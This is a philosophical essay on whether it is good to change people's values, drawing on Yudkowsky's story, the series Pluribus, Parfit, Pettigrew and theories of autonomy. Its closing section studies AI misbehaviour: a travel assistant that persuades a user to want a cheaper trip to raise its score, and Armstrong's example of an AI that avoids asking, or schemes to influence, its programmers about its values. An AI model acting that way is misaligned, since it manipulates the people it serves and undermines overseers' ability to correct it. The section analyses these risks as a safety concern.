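Another group of readers agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger and thought the story had failed to show it. One of them complained that he had simply asserted that the alteration was bad enough to justify the explosion. A longer reply in the same discussion tried to supply the missing argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Negative emotions do useful work in a human brain. Shame and guilt, for example, restrain people from hurting one another.
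2. If the Superhappies removed them, people would become more antisocial.
3. The Superhappies would then have to remove aggression as well, which would upset something else.
4. No natural model exists of a sane human who can't suffer, so at each step they would tend to copy their own minds.
5. The result would be a Superhappy with a few human features.

This worry is more specific than the general claim that value is fragile, and it could be tested. But it contradicts what the characters believe. Akon, who has as much reason as anyone to fear the change, expects altered people to be somewhat less than human but still to have art, stories and love. If he is right, the process stops early. The reader who proposed the argument suggested letting humans carry out the alterations themselves, so that they could stop when they disliked the results. He also wanted Yudkowsky to write a sequel to the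 first ending, showing what the altered humans were like.

Without such a sequel, readers have to imagine what would be lost, and their answers differ widely, which limits what the story can prove. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, Yudkowsky quotes a reader who had come to agree with him more and took this as a sign of manipulation. He also quotes Hanson, who objected that people's moral beliefs depend partly on the order in which they encounter dilemmas, so a skilled writer can lead readers to any conclusion he likes.

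Hanson's point is good, but here the order of events may have worked against the author. Readers meet the Babyeaters first and are eager to save the children, so they have already approved of altering another species when the Superhappies propose to alter humans. One reader in the discussion *moral truth in fiction* had preferred the Superhappy ending and reported that the story pushed them further towards it. A story that moves people in both directions is not very effective propaganda. It is still fair to ask anyone who wants to change the Babyeaters why humans should be exempt, even if every detail of the story is invented.

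### *Pluribus* and the joining

The Superhappies share their feelings but remain separate individuals. In *Pluribus*, a television series by the American writer Vince Gilligan that began on Apple TV in November 2025, almost all of humanity becomes a single mind. Astronomers pick up a radio signal from a distant star, and scientists find that it encodes an RNA molecule. When they make the molecule, it acts like a virus that links human brains. It spreads around the world, and within hours nearly everyone shares the same thoughts and memories, though thirteen people are immune.

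The joined are calm, affectionate and apparently happy. Crime and war have stopped, and nobody cares about race or rank any more. But nearly 900 million people died during the joining, and although the joined regret the deaths, they would do it again. One of the dead was Helen, the partner of the main character, a bad-tempered novelist called Carol Sturka.

They will not knowingly lie, though they may refuse to answer. They also refuse to kill anything, including plants, and will not even pick an apple. They eat stored food, fallen fruit and protein from the bodies of people who have died. This is not enough, and they expect mass starvation within about ten years. When Carol shouts at them, their bodies convulse everywhere at once, and her first outburst kills about 11 million people. Their gentleness is therefore a rule about their own actions, which they follow no matter how many people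 die as a result. A utilitarian would say they should harvest crops to prevent the starvation.

The thirteen survivors disagree about this. Koumba Diabaté, a cheerful man from Mauritania, points out that nobody is being robbed or murdered any more, and enjoys the luxuries the joined give him. Laxmi, from India, insists that her young son is still her son. Carol thinks the joining has destroyed everyone she knew. Manousos Oviedo, in Paraguay, won't accept even a meal from the joined, because he thinks everything they offer belongs to the people they have taken over.

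### Consent in *Pluribus*

The joined give Carol almost anything she asks for, including a live hand grenade, but they intend to make her one of them as soon as they work out how. One of them, Zosia, compares this to throwing a lifebelt to a drowning person, because nobody would wait for permission to do that. Carol asks whether she is drowning, and Zosia says that Carol is but doesn't know it.

The comparison assumes what Zosia needs to prove. Like Mill's bystander at the damaged bridge, a rescuer doesn't wait for consent because he can be nearly certain that a drowning woman wants to live. But Carol has seen what joining does to people, has had weeks to think about it and has said no, so joining her anyway would be hard paternalism.

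At first, Carol seems protected. The joined need her stem cells to adapt the virus to her, but they will not put a needle into her body without her permission, and she refuses. In the last episode of the first season, she learns that they are making stem cells from eggs she froze years earlier and expect to be ready within months. Zosia, who is by now Carol's lover, says the joined are doing it because they love Carol.

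The joined have kept their rule against invading Carol's body. But the rule protects her hip from a needle while leaving her mind unprotected, and if consent matters because it gives people control over their own lives, her mind needs the protection more. Feinberg held that a person has authority over the main decisions of her life as well as over her body, and it is hard to think of a bigger decision than whether to join.

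One survivor does consent. Kusimayu, a young woman in a Peruvian village, wants to be with her family again, and the joined prepare a version of the virus for her. Her neighbours sing to her as she breathes it in. Once she has joined, they stop singing because there is nobody left to sing for, and they all pack up and leave. She walks away from a young goat she was cuddling minutes before, and it follows her, bleating. She no longer loves the goat more than any other animal, though she isn't cruel to it, and perhaps nobody who loves everything equally could love it more. Her choice was free and she seems happy with it, so any objection has to be about what she lost.

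Apple ordered two seasons from the start. The first season ended in December 2025 with Carol bringing home an atomic bomb, and did not reveal whether the joining can be undone.

### One happy subject or billions

The joined say "we", but they also say there is only one of them. Whether they are one or many matters a great deal to anyone who adds up happiness. Suppose 8 billion people were alive before the joining, each with 7 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and 7.1 billion bodies remain, with 9 units of happiness and no suffering.

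| | Before the joining | If the joined are 7.1 billion subjects | If the joined are one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total happiness minus suffering** | 40 billion | 63.9 billion | 9 |
| **Average per subject** | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total suffering** | 16 billion | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian who thinks the joined are billions of subjects should consider the joining a great improvement despite the deaths, at least until the food runs out. If she thinks they are only one subject, she should consider it close to the worst thing that could have happened, hardly better than extinction. Someone who cares about average happiness, or only about reducing suffering, approves of the joining whether there is one subject or billions.

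The argument for counting the joined as billions of minds starts with the fact that each body still has its own brain, which is still doing whatever produces experience. Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in exactly the same state would produce two experiences, not one. The joined brains are in different states, since one body is flying a plane while another is mopping a floor, so if duplicates count separately, they surely should too.

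The argument that the joined are one subject starts from the human brain, which has two halves connected by a thick bundle of nerve fibres. Nobody counts an ordinary person as two people. If the connection between the halves makes them one subject, then an equally good connection between Carol's neighbours should make them one subject too. The joined seem to have such a connection, because whatever one body learns, all of them know.

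Surgeons have cut this bundle of fibres in some patients with severe epilepsy. In experiments, the two halves of a patient's brain can respond separately to different pictures, although in daily life the patient behaves like one person. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in these patients. If he is right, the joined people may not amount to a whole number of minds either, and the count could lie between one and 7.1 billion. On the figures above, the joining increases total happiness only if the count is more than about 4.4 billion (40 billion divided by 9).

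A hedonist may not need to count subjects, because she cares about how much pleasure there is and not how it is divided up. A mind that runs on 7.1 billion brains might have 7.1 billion times as much pleasure as an ordinary person, in which case the last column should contain the same total as the middle one. The figure of 9 is right only if one enormous mind can enjoy itself no more than one woman can, and there is little reason to believe either that or the opposite. When a thousand people enjoy a concert, there are a thousand experiences of enjoyment, and it is unclear whether linking their brains would preserve them all or merge them into one.

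This reply doesn't help a hedonist who cares only about people who already exist. She needs to know whether Carol's neighbours still exist, which depends on whether a person can survive so great a change. If they don't, the joining killed nearly everyone on Earth and replaced them with one happy stranger, much like the replacement case Knutsson used against traditional utilitarians. Laxmi's son would be dead, and she would be living with a kind and attentive being who remembers everything about him.

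## Whether prior or later values should judge the result

Joining ended Kusimayu's special love for her goat. She lost something precious by her old values but nothing by her new ones, so whether joining was good for her seems to depend on which values we use to judge it.

Prior values are the values a person holds before an alteration, and later values are those she holds after it. Some invented scores show how much can depend on the choice between them. Suppose a drug would make a composer stop caring about music and care above all about nursing the sick, and that she would then retrain as a nurse. The scores say how good each life is, out of 100:

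| | She stays a composer | She becomes a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| **By her prior values** | 60 | 10 |
| **By her later values** | 20 | 95 |

She should refuse the drug according to her prior values, but if she took it, her later values would make her glad she had. Another rule is to score each life by the values she would hold while living it, which gives 60 for the composer's life and 95 for the nurse's. This favours the drug, but it assumes that a point on the first row's scale is worth the same as a point on the second's.

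We could also give the two sets of values fixed weights that add up to one. If *w* is the weight of her later values, the nurse's life scores 10(1 − *w*) + 95*w* and the composer's scores 60(1 − *w*) + 20*w*. The nurse's life scores higher, and the drug is worth taking, if *w* is greater than 0.4. With equal weights, the nurse's life scores 52.5 and the composer's scores 40. The composer may well ask why values she doesn't hold, and never will hold unless she takes the drug, should count at all.

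### Why later approval is not enough

If later values decide, whoever alters people also controls how the alteration is judged. Suppose officials give the composer a weak dose, and she becomes a nurse who still misses her piano and wishes they had left her alone. By her later values, they made a mistake. If a second dose then removed the rest of her love of music, she would no longer object, and the result would count as good under this rule because the brainwashing was more thorough.

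Later approval can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the person's values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child so much that she would not exchange it for the healthy one she could have had. She can predict that she will be glad she did not wait, but that is a bad reason not to wait. The same doubt arises when psychiatric patients come to approve of treatment they once refused.

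The standard case against counting desires that somebody else has induced is an addict who craves a joyless drug every morning. Parfit (1984) used it in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, against what he called *summative* theories, which add up all of a person's fulfilled desires according to their strength and subtract the unfulfilled ones. Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 9 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 50. After six mornings the fulfilled cravings total 54, so a summative theory implies that whoever made him an addict has benefited him.

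Parfit considered ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony would prefer not to have her desire for the pain to stop, so a theory that ignored such desires would imply that agony can't be bad for her. He favored a *global* theory, which counts only preferences about a whole life or a large part of it. The addict would rather not be addicted, before the injection and ever after, so the global theory correctly counts the injection as a harm.

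A global theory can discount the addict's craving because he goes on regretting his addiction. The composer's drug, however, would change her preferences about her life as a whole, and as a nurse she would have no regrets. The theory gives us no reason to discount an ideal that a person wholeheartedly accepts, even if a drug produced it.

### Why prior values should not always win

Judging the result only by prior values would prevent brainwashing from being justified by the approval it produces, but it also makes it hard to count moral progress as a gain. Suppose a year among abolitionists would convince a slave owner in the 1780s to free everyone he owns. By his prior values, he would lose a fortune and get nothing he wants in return, so by this rule he should stay away from abolitionists.

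Some changes can be improvements by a person's prior values. If the slave owner already believed that cruelty was wrong but had never looked at how his overseers behaved, he could see learning to care about their cruelty as an improvement. Some people also wish they had different values. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything he does but would like to value it slightly less, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect.

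Pettigrew argues that second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, cannot settle every dispute because they may change too. The composer wants to be someone who loves music, and the nurse will want to be someone who loves nursing, so the same dispute arises between their second-order preferences. He also sees no reason why second-order preferences should always take priority, since Giang could remove the conflict just as well by ceasing to wish that he were more frivolous.

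One of the best-known arguments for obeying prior values comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise never to do so, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing.

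Suppose that in middle age he does beg her. Many readers feel that she should keep her promise to the young man, but this may be partly because his cause was good and the peasants need the land. If as a young man he had promised his estates to a movement that persecuted Jews, and had repented at fifty, hardly anyone would think his wife should hold him to it. The example may therefore show only that we prefer good values to bad ones.

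Pettigrew describes a milder version in which neither set of values is bad. Fernando can now irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do it, but he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money. It is much harder to say here that the young Fernando's values should prevail. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) also asks whose autonomy is at stake when people bind themselves like this. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, Fernando is directing his own life, but if it belongs to the self at a particular time, the young Fernando is taking an option away from the old one.

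Earlier preferences do seem to deserve priority in cases of temptation. Pettigrew's example is someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he logs on he will want thirty, and that afterwards he will wish he had stopped at five. We readily side with his earlier preference. But his wish for thirty minutes vanishes as soon as he logs off, whereas the nurse would keep her new values for the rest of her life, so they resemble a temptation only in being new.

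### Scoring each life by the values held in it

*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses a woman who will wish she were single if she marries and will wish she were married if she stays single. She will regret either choice, so a rule to avoid regret can't help her decide. Bykvist argues that what is prudent depends on how she feels about a life while she is leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant.

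Suppose that if a woman marries, she will rate marriage 8 and single life 12, and that if she stays single, she will rate single life 5 and marriage 9. On Bykvist's view, we should compare how she would rate each life while living it. She should therefore marry, since 8 is higher than 5, even though she will spend her marriage wishing she had stayed single. This recommendation seems less perverse given that she would also regret staying single and would like that life less.

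The same view favors the drug, because the nurse's 95 is higher than the composer's 60. It at least gives no weight to the nurse's low opinion of composing, so officials would gain nothing by teaching her to despise her old life, although they would still gain by making her love nursing.

Parfit reached a similar position by considering a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He would never regret either choice. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. He concluded that we should compare how glad he would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad about the party but very glad about the play, the play gives him the better evening. A woman can therefore be glad of her life from beginning to end even though she could have had a better one.

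These views still leave a puzzle about what "better for her" means. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that we risk contradicting ourselves if we use a woman's preferences to determine which of two lives is better for her, and her desires to determine whether each life is good for her. In the marriage example, the wife prefers the single life, which suggests that it would be better for her, yet the strength of her feelings about each life while living it favours marriage.

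The comparison of 60 with 95 also depends on whether both selves use the same scale. Perhaps the drug makes the composer more enthusiastic in general, and she would have given 50 to what the nurse gives 95. In that case the composer's life scores higher. One proposal that Pettigrew discusses, the Zero-One Rule, gives each self's worst possible outcome the lowest score and her best the highest. If these two lives are the only possible ones, the composer's life scores 100 by her prior values and the nurse's scores 100 by her later values, so the rule that favoured the drug now gives a tie. A hedonist avoids much of this problem because she measures both lives on a single scale, how they feel.

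### Pettigrew's collective of selves

The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. In his view, whichever self has to make a decision makes it on behalf of all of them, rather like a government choosing for citizens who disagree.

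In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) scores each possible history by a weighted average of the scores given by the selves who exist in that history. If the composer refuses the drug, the nurse never exists, so the composer's life scores 60 whatever the weights are. The nurse's life still scores 10(1 − *w*) + 95*w*, which is more than 60 only if *w* is greater than about 0.59. The threshold rises from 0.4 because the nurse's contempt for the composer's life no longer counts.

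He applies the method to two versions of the adoption decision, with three quarters of the weight on the present self and a quarter on the future one:

| | Child-free life | Parent's life |
|---|---|---|
| **First version, before deciding** | 12 | 8 |
| **First version, after adopting** | 4 | 128 |
| **First version, weighted result** | 12 | 38 |
| **Second version, before deciding** | 120 | 128 |
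| **Second version, after adopting** | 8 | 12 |
| **Second version, weighted result** | 120 | 99 |

In the first version, he prefers to stay child-free, but his future self would love being a parent so much that he should adopt. In the second, he prefers to be a parent and would still prefer it after adopting, yet he should stay child-free because adopting would make him care much less about his life as a whole. The second result is an achievement, since a rule based only on which life he prefers before and after adopting gets this case wrong.

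The present self sets the weights. Pettigrew thinks it must normally give every other self some weight, and perhaps more to a future self whom the decision will especially affect, or to a past self who made sacrifices. Beyond that, it has a good deal of freedom, and people often give less weight to a future self they don't recognise themselves in. The present self may give no weight to a self whose values it finds morally abhorrent.

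But in the first version, the future parent needs a weight of only a little over one thirtieth to win. This makes the method vulnerable to manufactured enthusiasm. If the composer gives the nurse a weight of 0.1, the nurse's life scores 9 + 0.1*x*, where *x* is the nurse's own score for it. This beats 60 if *x* is more than 510. A strong enough drug could therefore make the nurse's life score higher at any weight above zero, unless there is a limit to how highly anyone can score a life. With a limit of 100 and a weight of 0.1, the nurse's life could score at most 19.

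The exemption for abhorrent values protects people from some drugs, but it brings back the problem with judging by prior values. If the slave owner finds abolitionism morally abhorrent, then under the exemption he owes nothing to the man he would become after a year with the abolitionists.

### Paul on choosing without knowing the scores

All these calculations work only if the composer can know what she would think of a nurse's life. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some of life's biggest choices, nobody can know this in advance. Friedman (2015) quotes her definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and *personally* transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences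 being herself. Becoming a parent may be both, in which case a childless woman can't score life with her future child in advance.

Paul suggests that she could instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be like. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* presents the idea that even a choice that leads to hardship brings revelation, because living authentically includes finding out what it is like to live with the results of one's choices.

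One reply is that the composer can treat the nurse's score as uncertain and estimate it from the scores of musicians who took the drug. If half of them now score their lives at 95 and the other half at 30, she can expect 62.5, which is slightly better than 60. Paul would worry that if she decides by consulting other people's scores, she is not really choosing for herself. That worry seems overdone for a drug with a long record, but reasonable for one that nobody has tried.

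Paul's proposal gives little support to altering people without asking them. If officials drug a composer in her sleep, she will make discoveries, but she will be living with the results of a choice the officials made.

### When a government changes the people who judge it

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, proposed testing a nudge by asking whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) admits that the test is ambiguous. The test works well when a nudge helps people satisfy clear preferences they already had, or helps them with a self-control problem. It works less well when people would be content with several outcomes, or when the nudge itself shapes the preferences by which they judge it.

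Paul and Sunstein pressed this difficulty in a 2019 paper. In Pettigrew's illustration, a government nudges a man to adopt a child when he would rather stay child-free. He comes to love the child, and when asked later, he says that of course he is glad of the nudge. Pettigrew then supposes that the government used subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. The grateful father approves of those too, so the government passes the test.

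Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, say that the test may give no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think a direct comparison of wellbeing might settle such cases, although there are serious questions about whether the lives are comparable at all. The same questions apply to comparing the composer's 60 with the nurse's 95.

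A natural fix is to ask people what they prefer both before and after the change. That would protect the composer, who objects beforehand, but it would let a government push someone into the second version of the adoption case, where he prefers parenthood at both times and ends up caring little about his life. Pettigrew therefore asks whether the nudge gives the person a higher weighted score, both with the weights she sets before it and with the weights she sets after it.

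This makes some surprising nudges legitimate. With weights of three quarters and a quarter, a government may nudge a man towards adoption even though he now prefers to stay child-free. But Pettigrew requires the government first to find out what weights people use or, if they have never set any, to have strong evidence of how they would set them. If a man would set them in favour of staying child-free, nudging him towards adoption is wrong.

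Pettigrew objects to the nudge because a government that may shape its citizens' ends has too much power, and he compares such nudges to party political propaganda in schools. He doesn't object that it violates the man's autonomy, since on a common account a person is autonomous if he endorses his ends on reflection, and the new father does. The objection about power applies with more force to the composer's drug, because she could ignore a nudge but not the drug.

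### What realists and subjectivists can say

A moral realist thinks some values are correct regardless of what anyone believes, so she can judge the result by a standard that doesn't depend on the composer's values before or after the drug. If nursing the sick is much more worthwhile than writing quartets, the drug improves the composer's life by that standard. A drug that turned a nurse into a torturer would make the nurse's life worse, however much the nurse enjoyed it.

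The realist still has to act without being sure which values are correct. Suppose she assigns probability *p* to the composer's later values being correct and 1 − *p* to the prior ones. If she can put the scores on one scale, the calculation is the same as for fixed weights, and she should favour the drug if *p* is more than 0.4. But *p* depends on evidence, so a second dose does not raise it. A year with the abolitionists might change the slave owner's mind by giving him reasons, and the fact that good reasons would change his mind is some evidence that he is wrong.

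This reply depends on how the later opinion comes about. Pettigrew examines the principle that people's present confidence should match the confidence they expect to have later. If a man knows that tomorrow he will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, he should be 70% confident now. The principle is sensible if he will know more tomorrow, but not if a drug will merely have raised his confidence. Applied to values, it would require Fernando to start favouring his children today, because he knows he will favour them later. He should do so only if growing old will teach him something about what matters.

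An ideal-observer theorist asks what someone would choose after fully informed reflection. Parfit quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's related idea that a man's good is what he would *now* want if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of everything he could do. The word "now" means that the man starts from his prior values. A fully informed composer might still refuse, and a fully informed nurse might still be glad she took the drug. The values people start from would not matter if all informed people eventually agreed, but the Babyeaters in Yudkowsky's story know every relevant fact and still eat their children.

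Informed people can also want strange things. Parfit cites John Rawls's example of a man who knows he could make great advances in applied mathematics but would still rather count blades of grass. He adds the example of a man who, fully informed, wants to cause as much undetected pain as he can. Sidgwick gave up the purely factual account and required that a person's desires be in harmony with reason, which brings his view much closer to realism.

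A subjectivist judges by her present values. Yudkowsky illustrated the appeal of this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone murdered and can foresee that he would become a murderer. It makes no difference to him that he would be delighted with the murders afterwards. Any theory on which Gandhi should give that delight much weight would be hard to take seriously.

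But a murderer could use the same reasoning to refuse a pill that would turn him into Gandhi. The subjectivist can accept this, since she can judge the murderer by her own present values rather than his. She may want him to swallow the pill, and even want the authorities to give it to him. Likewise, a subjectivist official may judge the composer's case by his own preference for nurses, and subjectivism alone doesn't oblige him to care what the composer wants. If he defers to her, it is because he values letting people run their own lives.

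"Present values" also refers to different values before and after someone takes a pill. Murder is wrong by Gandhi's present values before he takes it, but not afterwards. Subjectivists can therefore tell people clearly what to do at each moment, but they can call one Gandhi right and the other wrong only by their own values. A realist can say that one is right whoever is speaking, but she has difficulty showing how she knows, especially if her critics suspect that the values she calls correct are just the ones she grew up with and adjusted to, as other people adjust to a lack of options.

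### Whether the composer survives

So far, this report has treated the composer and the nurse as the same woman. The nobleman told his wife to regard his later self as a different person. If he was right, the 95 in the table at the start belongs to somebody new, and the drug brings an early end to the composer's life, which scored 60. Officials who gave her the drug could not say that they had acted for her own good, because they would have replaced her with someone else. Someone who painlessly killed a woman and raised a happier child in her place could not say so either.

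In *Comments*, Parfit (1986) defended the view that a person's continued existence consists only of physical and psychological connections, with no deeper fact behind them. He concluded that compensating someone at one time for a burden at another can be as problematic as making one person suffer and compensating someone else. If so, it would not be enough to point out that the nurse gains more than the composer loses.

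Psychological connections come in degrees, so the drug might preserve her only in part. Suppose the composer cares about each future self in proportion to how strongly it is connected to her, and that she is fully connected to the woman she would be without the drug. Life as a nurse with half the usual connections would be worth 47.5 to her, less than the 60 for staying a composer. She would have a selfish reason to take the drug only if the connection were stronger than about 63%. But she would also become less connected to her present self if she stayed a composer, so the actual threshold would be lower.

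Some Kantians reply that even if Parfit is right about what persons are, anyone who has to decide how to live has good practical reasons to treat herself as one continuing person. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these replies fail. The replies do at least describe how people usually behave. For example, Fernando pays into his pension although he knows that the old man who draws it will disagree with him about charity, and he doesn't think of the payments as gifts to a stranger.

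The composer's case looks more like Fernando's than like a death. The nurse would remember writing the quartets, recognize her mother's voice, and still owe any debts from before she took the drug. Her ruling passion would change, as it often does when people convert to a religion or have children. Kusimayu's case is much harder, because she loses all her personal attachments and gains several billion people's memories along with her own. If that was a death, she chose it believing that she would be with her family.

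## Which ways of changing a person's values are legitimate

We cannot always judge whether the drug was good for the composer by her earlier values or by her later ones, so it may help to look at how she acquired the later ones. If, instead of taking the drug, she had spent a year visiting a friend in hospital and gradually come to care more about nursing than music, she would have ended up with the same values, but hardly anyone would object.

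### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes out of reach and declares them too green. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, made the fox the standard example of an *adaptive preference*, a preference formed by adjusting to a lack of options. Elster points out that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is sure he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would still see no loss in doing so, because the fox doesn't want the grapes.

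The fox in the fable has a false belief about the grapes. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton notes that the fox could instead have stopped wanting them, which would have matched his desires to the world without any mistake. Elster thought this still wasn't good enough, for two reasons. If people's preferences can adapt to anything, every policy will satisfy them, so a theory based on satisfaction can't tell us which policy to choose. The fox would also have been better off if somebody had given him the grapes.

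Elster objected to only some adjustments of desire. A Buddhist who trains himself to want less carries out a plan for his own character. By contrast, the desires of the fox in the fable of the sour grapes change "behind his back", through a process he neither chose nor noticed.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to people living in lasting deprivation, who often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems attainable. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, likewise argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She describes malnourished women in a southern Indian village who had no reliable clean water and showed no anger about it. After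 a government programme taught them to see their situation differently, they began to protest and ask for better services.

Someone's satisfaction does not show that her preferences deserve weight, but that doesn't mean anyone may change them. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, an article from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, calls Sen a paternalist in its title. That charge would be fair if Sen's doubts led officials to replace the women's preferences with their own. But a government can dig a well and leave the women to decide whether to use it. If people want little because they have few options, the natural remedy is to give them more options, which doesn't override anyone's preferences.

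### Adapting to disability

Some critics treat disabled people's contentment as another case of sour grapes. A woman who has used a wheelchair since an accident at twenty says that she would not go back to her old body if she could, and a critic answers that she has stopped wanting it only because she can't have it.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes and others reply that adapting to a disability can be reasonable. Everyone adjusts to what is possible. A man who is too short for professional basketball may take up climbing and come to love it, and nobody tells him that his love of it doesn't count. A critic who treats the woman's preference differently has to assume that her disability makes her life worse. She denies that, so he can't use her adaptation as evidence that she is wrong.

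This doesn't make every adaptation reasonable. We have good evidence that malnutrition harms people whether or not they mind it. We can also look at what people do when their options improve. The fox would presumably eat the grapes if somebody handed them to him. If the woman would still decline a cure after talking to people who had taken it, her preference is very different from his.

### Approval and history

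Philosophers have proposed two main tests for whether a value is a person's own. Under the first, the *endorsement test*, a value is her own if she approves of it on reflection. Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 version compares what people want with what they want to want. An addict's craving fails this test if he hates having it, while a nurse's concern for her patients passes if she is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought a value could pass regardless of where it came from.

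Under a *history test*, it matters how a person came to hold a value. In John Christman's 1991 version, a value is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention, provided she can think clearly about it and is not deceiving herself.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now approves of her devotion to philosophy as much as Ann does, so whether they endorse their values doesn't distinguish them. Mele thought that only Ann's values were her own, because the brainwashers had bypassed Beth's capacity to control her mental life.

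The two tests agree about most ordinary changes and disagree about the worst ones:

| How her values changed | Does she approve of them on reflection? | Did they arise through means she would accept? |
|---|---|---|
| **Education** | Usually | Yes, if she could question her teachers |
| **Psychotherapy** | Usually | Yes, if the therapist was open about the aims |
| **Falling in love** | Usually, though some people love against their better judgement | Usually, though she didn't plan it |
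| **Indoctrination** | Often | No, if it worked by stopping her from asking questions |
| **A secret drug** | Yes, if the drug is strong enough | No, unless she would have agreed to it |

Any test that condemned falling in love would be too strict. Love bypasses reasoning almost as thoroughly as a drug does, but it passes Christman's test because most people who notice themselves falling in love don't resist. If a man struggles against falling for his brother's wife, his love fails both tests, and he would probably agree that he shouldn't live by it.

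Consent to a method can have limits, as it does in psychotherapy. A client who asks for help with anxiety accepts that she may come out with somewhat different priorities. But if her therapist believes that careers make women unhappy and steers every session towards that view, her consent does not cover this.

The history test is harder to apply to education, because small children have no settled values by which to accept or reject a method. Christman's version lets the adult look back and judge. But a man whose sect raised him never to question its leader may look back and approve of everything, so this version must rely mainly on its requirement that he can think clearly. On this view, although schools and sects both instil values, the sect's methods are illegitimate because they damage the child's ability to reconsider those values later.

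With the secret drug, we have to decide whose acceptance counts. The nurse's acceptance proves little, because the drug produced it. If we ask the composer instead, we seem to be judging by prior values again, which risks ruling out moral progress.

The history test can avoid that risk if it concerns the means and not the result. The slave owner might accept that hearing witnesses is a fair way to change a man's mind, even though he would be appalled by where it would lead him. The composer does not think secretly drugging people is a fair way to change anyone's mind. This solution works less well for someone who rejects argument itself, such as a believer who refuses to read any critic of his church.

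Values that arose illegitimately may still deserve respect. The history test implies that the officials wronged the composer, but not that anyone may secretly give the nurse an antidote thirty years later.

### Working towards values one does not yet hold

Both tests are easiest to apply to values that a person already has. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard studies people who are still acquiring them. For example, a student may find classical music dull but suspect that she is missing something. She takes a course, goes to concerts and promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end of the symphony. The best reason to listen is that the music is beautiful, but she can't yet hear that it is. Callard calls reasons like hers *proleptic* because they rest on a partial grasp of a value that she hopes to understand better later.

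Callard gives a different answer to Paul's puzzle about choosing a life without knowing what it will be like. She thinks people seldom acquire a new value all at once. They work towards it, and along the way they get better at judging whether it is worth having. The composer might suspect that she underrates the nurse's life, and volunteer at a hospital one day a week to find out. If she still finds the work dreary, she can stop.

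Aspiration explains how someone can take part in changing her own values, but not why the new ones should be good. A lonely young man may join a violent movement because he senses that its members have something he lacks, and work hard until he shares their hatred. Aspiration also can't be necessary for a legitimate change, since people seldom fall in love by working at it.

### When a system can change what people want

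The fox adjusted his own desires, but someone whose success depends on satisfying other people could adjust those people's desires instead. AI researchers worry about this because developers often train AI systems to maximize measures of people's satisfaction.

Suppose a woman asks an AI travel assistant to arrange a month in Patagonia. Her satisfaction is worth 120 points to the system, and arranging the trip costs it 100. It could instead persuade her that she would rather spend a weekend at a nearby lake, and then book that:

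| | Value of her satisfaction | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meet her existing wish** | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| **Persuade her to want the lake, and book it** | 120 | 15 | 105 |

A system that maximises the net score will persuade her, even if nobody designed it to manipulate anyone. The endorsement test may not protect her, because once persuaded she really wants the lake and may be glad she does. A penalty of more than 85 points for changing her mind would remove the advantage, but it would also discourage the assistant from warning her that she had picked the stormiest month. Experiments can test how easily chatbots change people's minds in practice.

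*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), an early technical proposal, dealt with the related problem that an AI system that learns its values from people might manipulate what they teach it. In the paper's example, the system assigns equal probability to baking cakes and killing people being the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, with an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it can predict that they will answer "cake", asking will leave it with one cake and a score of 1, so it does better by not asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would do better by scheming to get the answer "cake".

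Armstrong's remedy is to adjust the system's score whenever its values change. When they change from *u* to *v*, the score becomes

*v* − E(*v*) + E(*u*),

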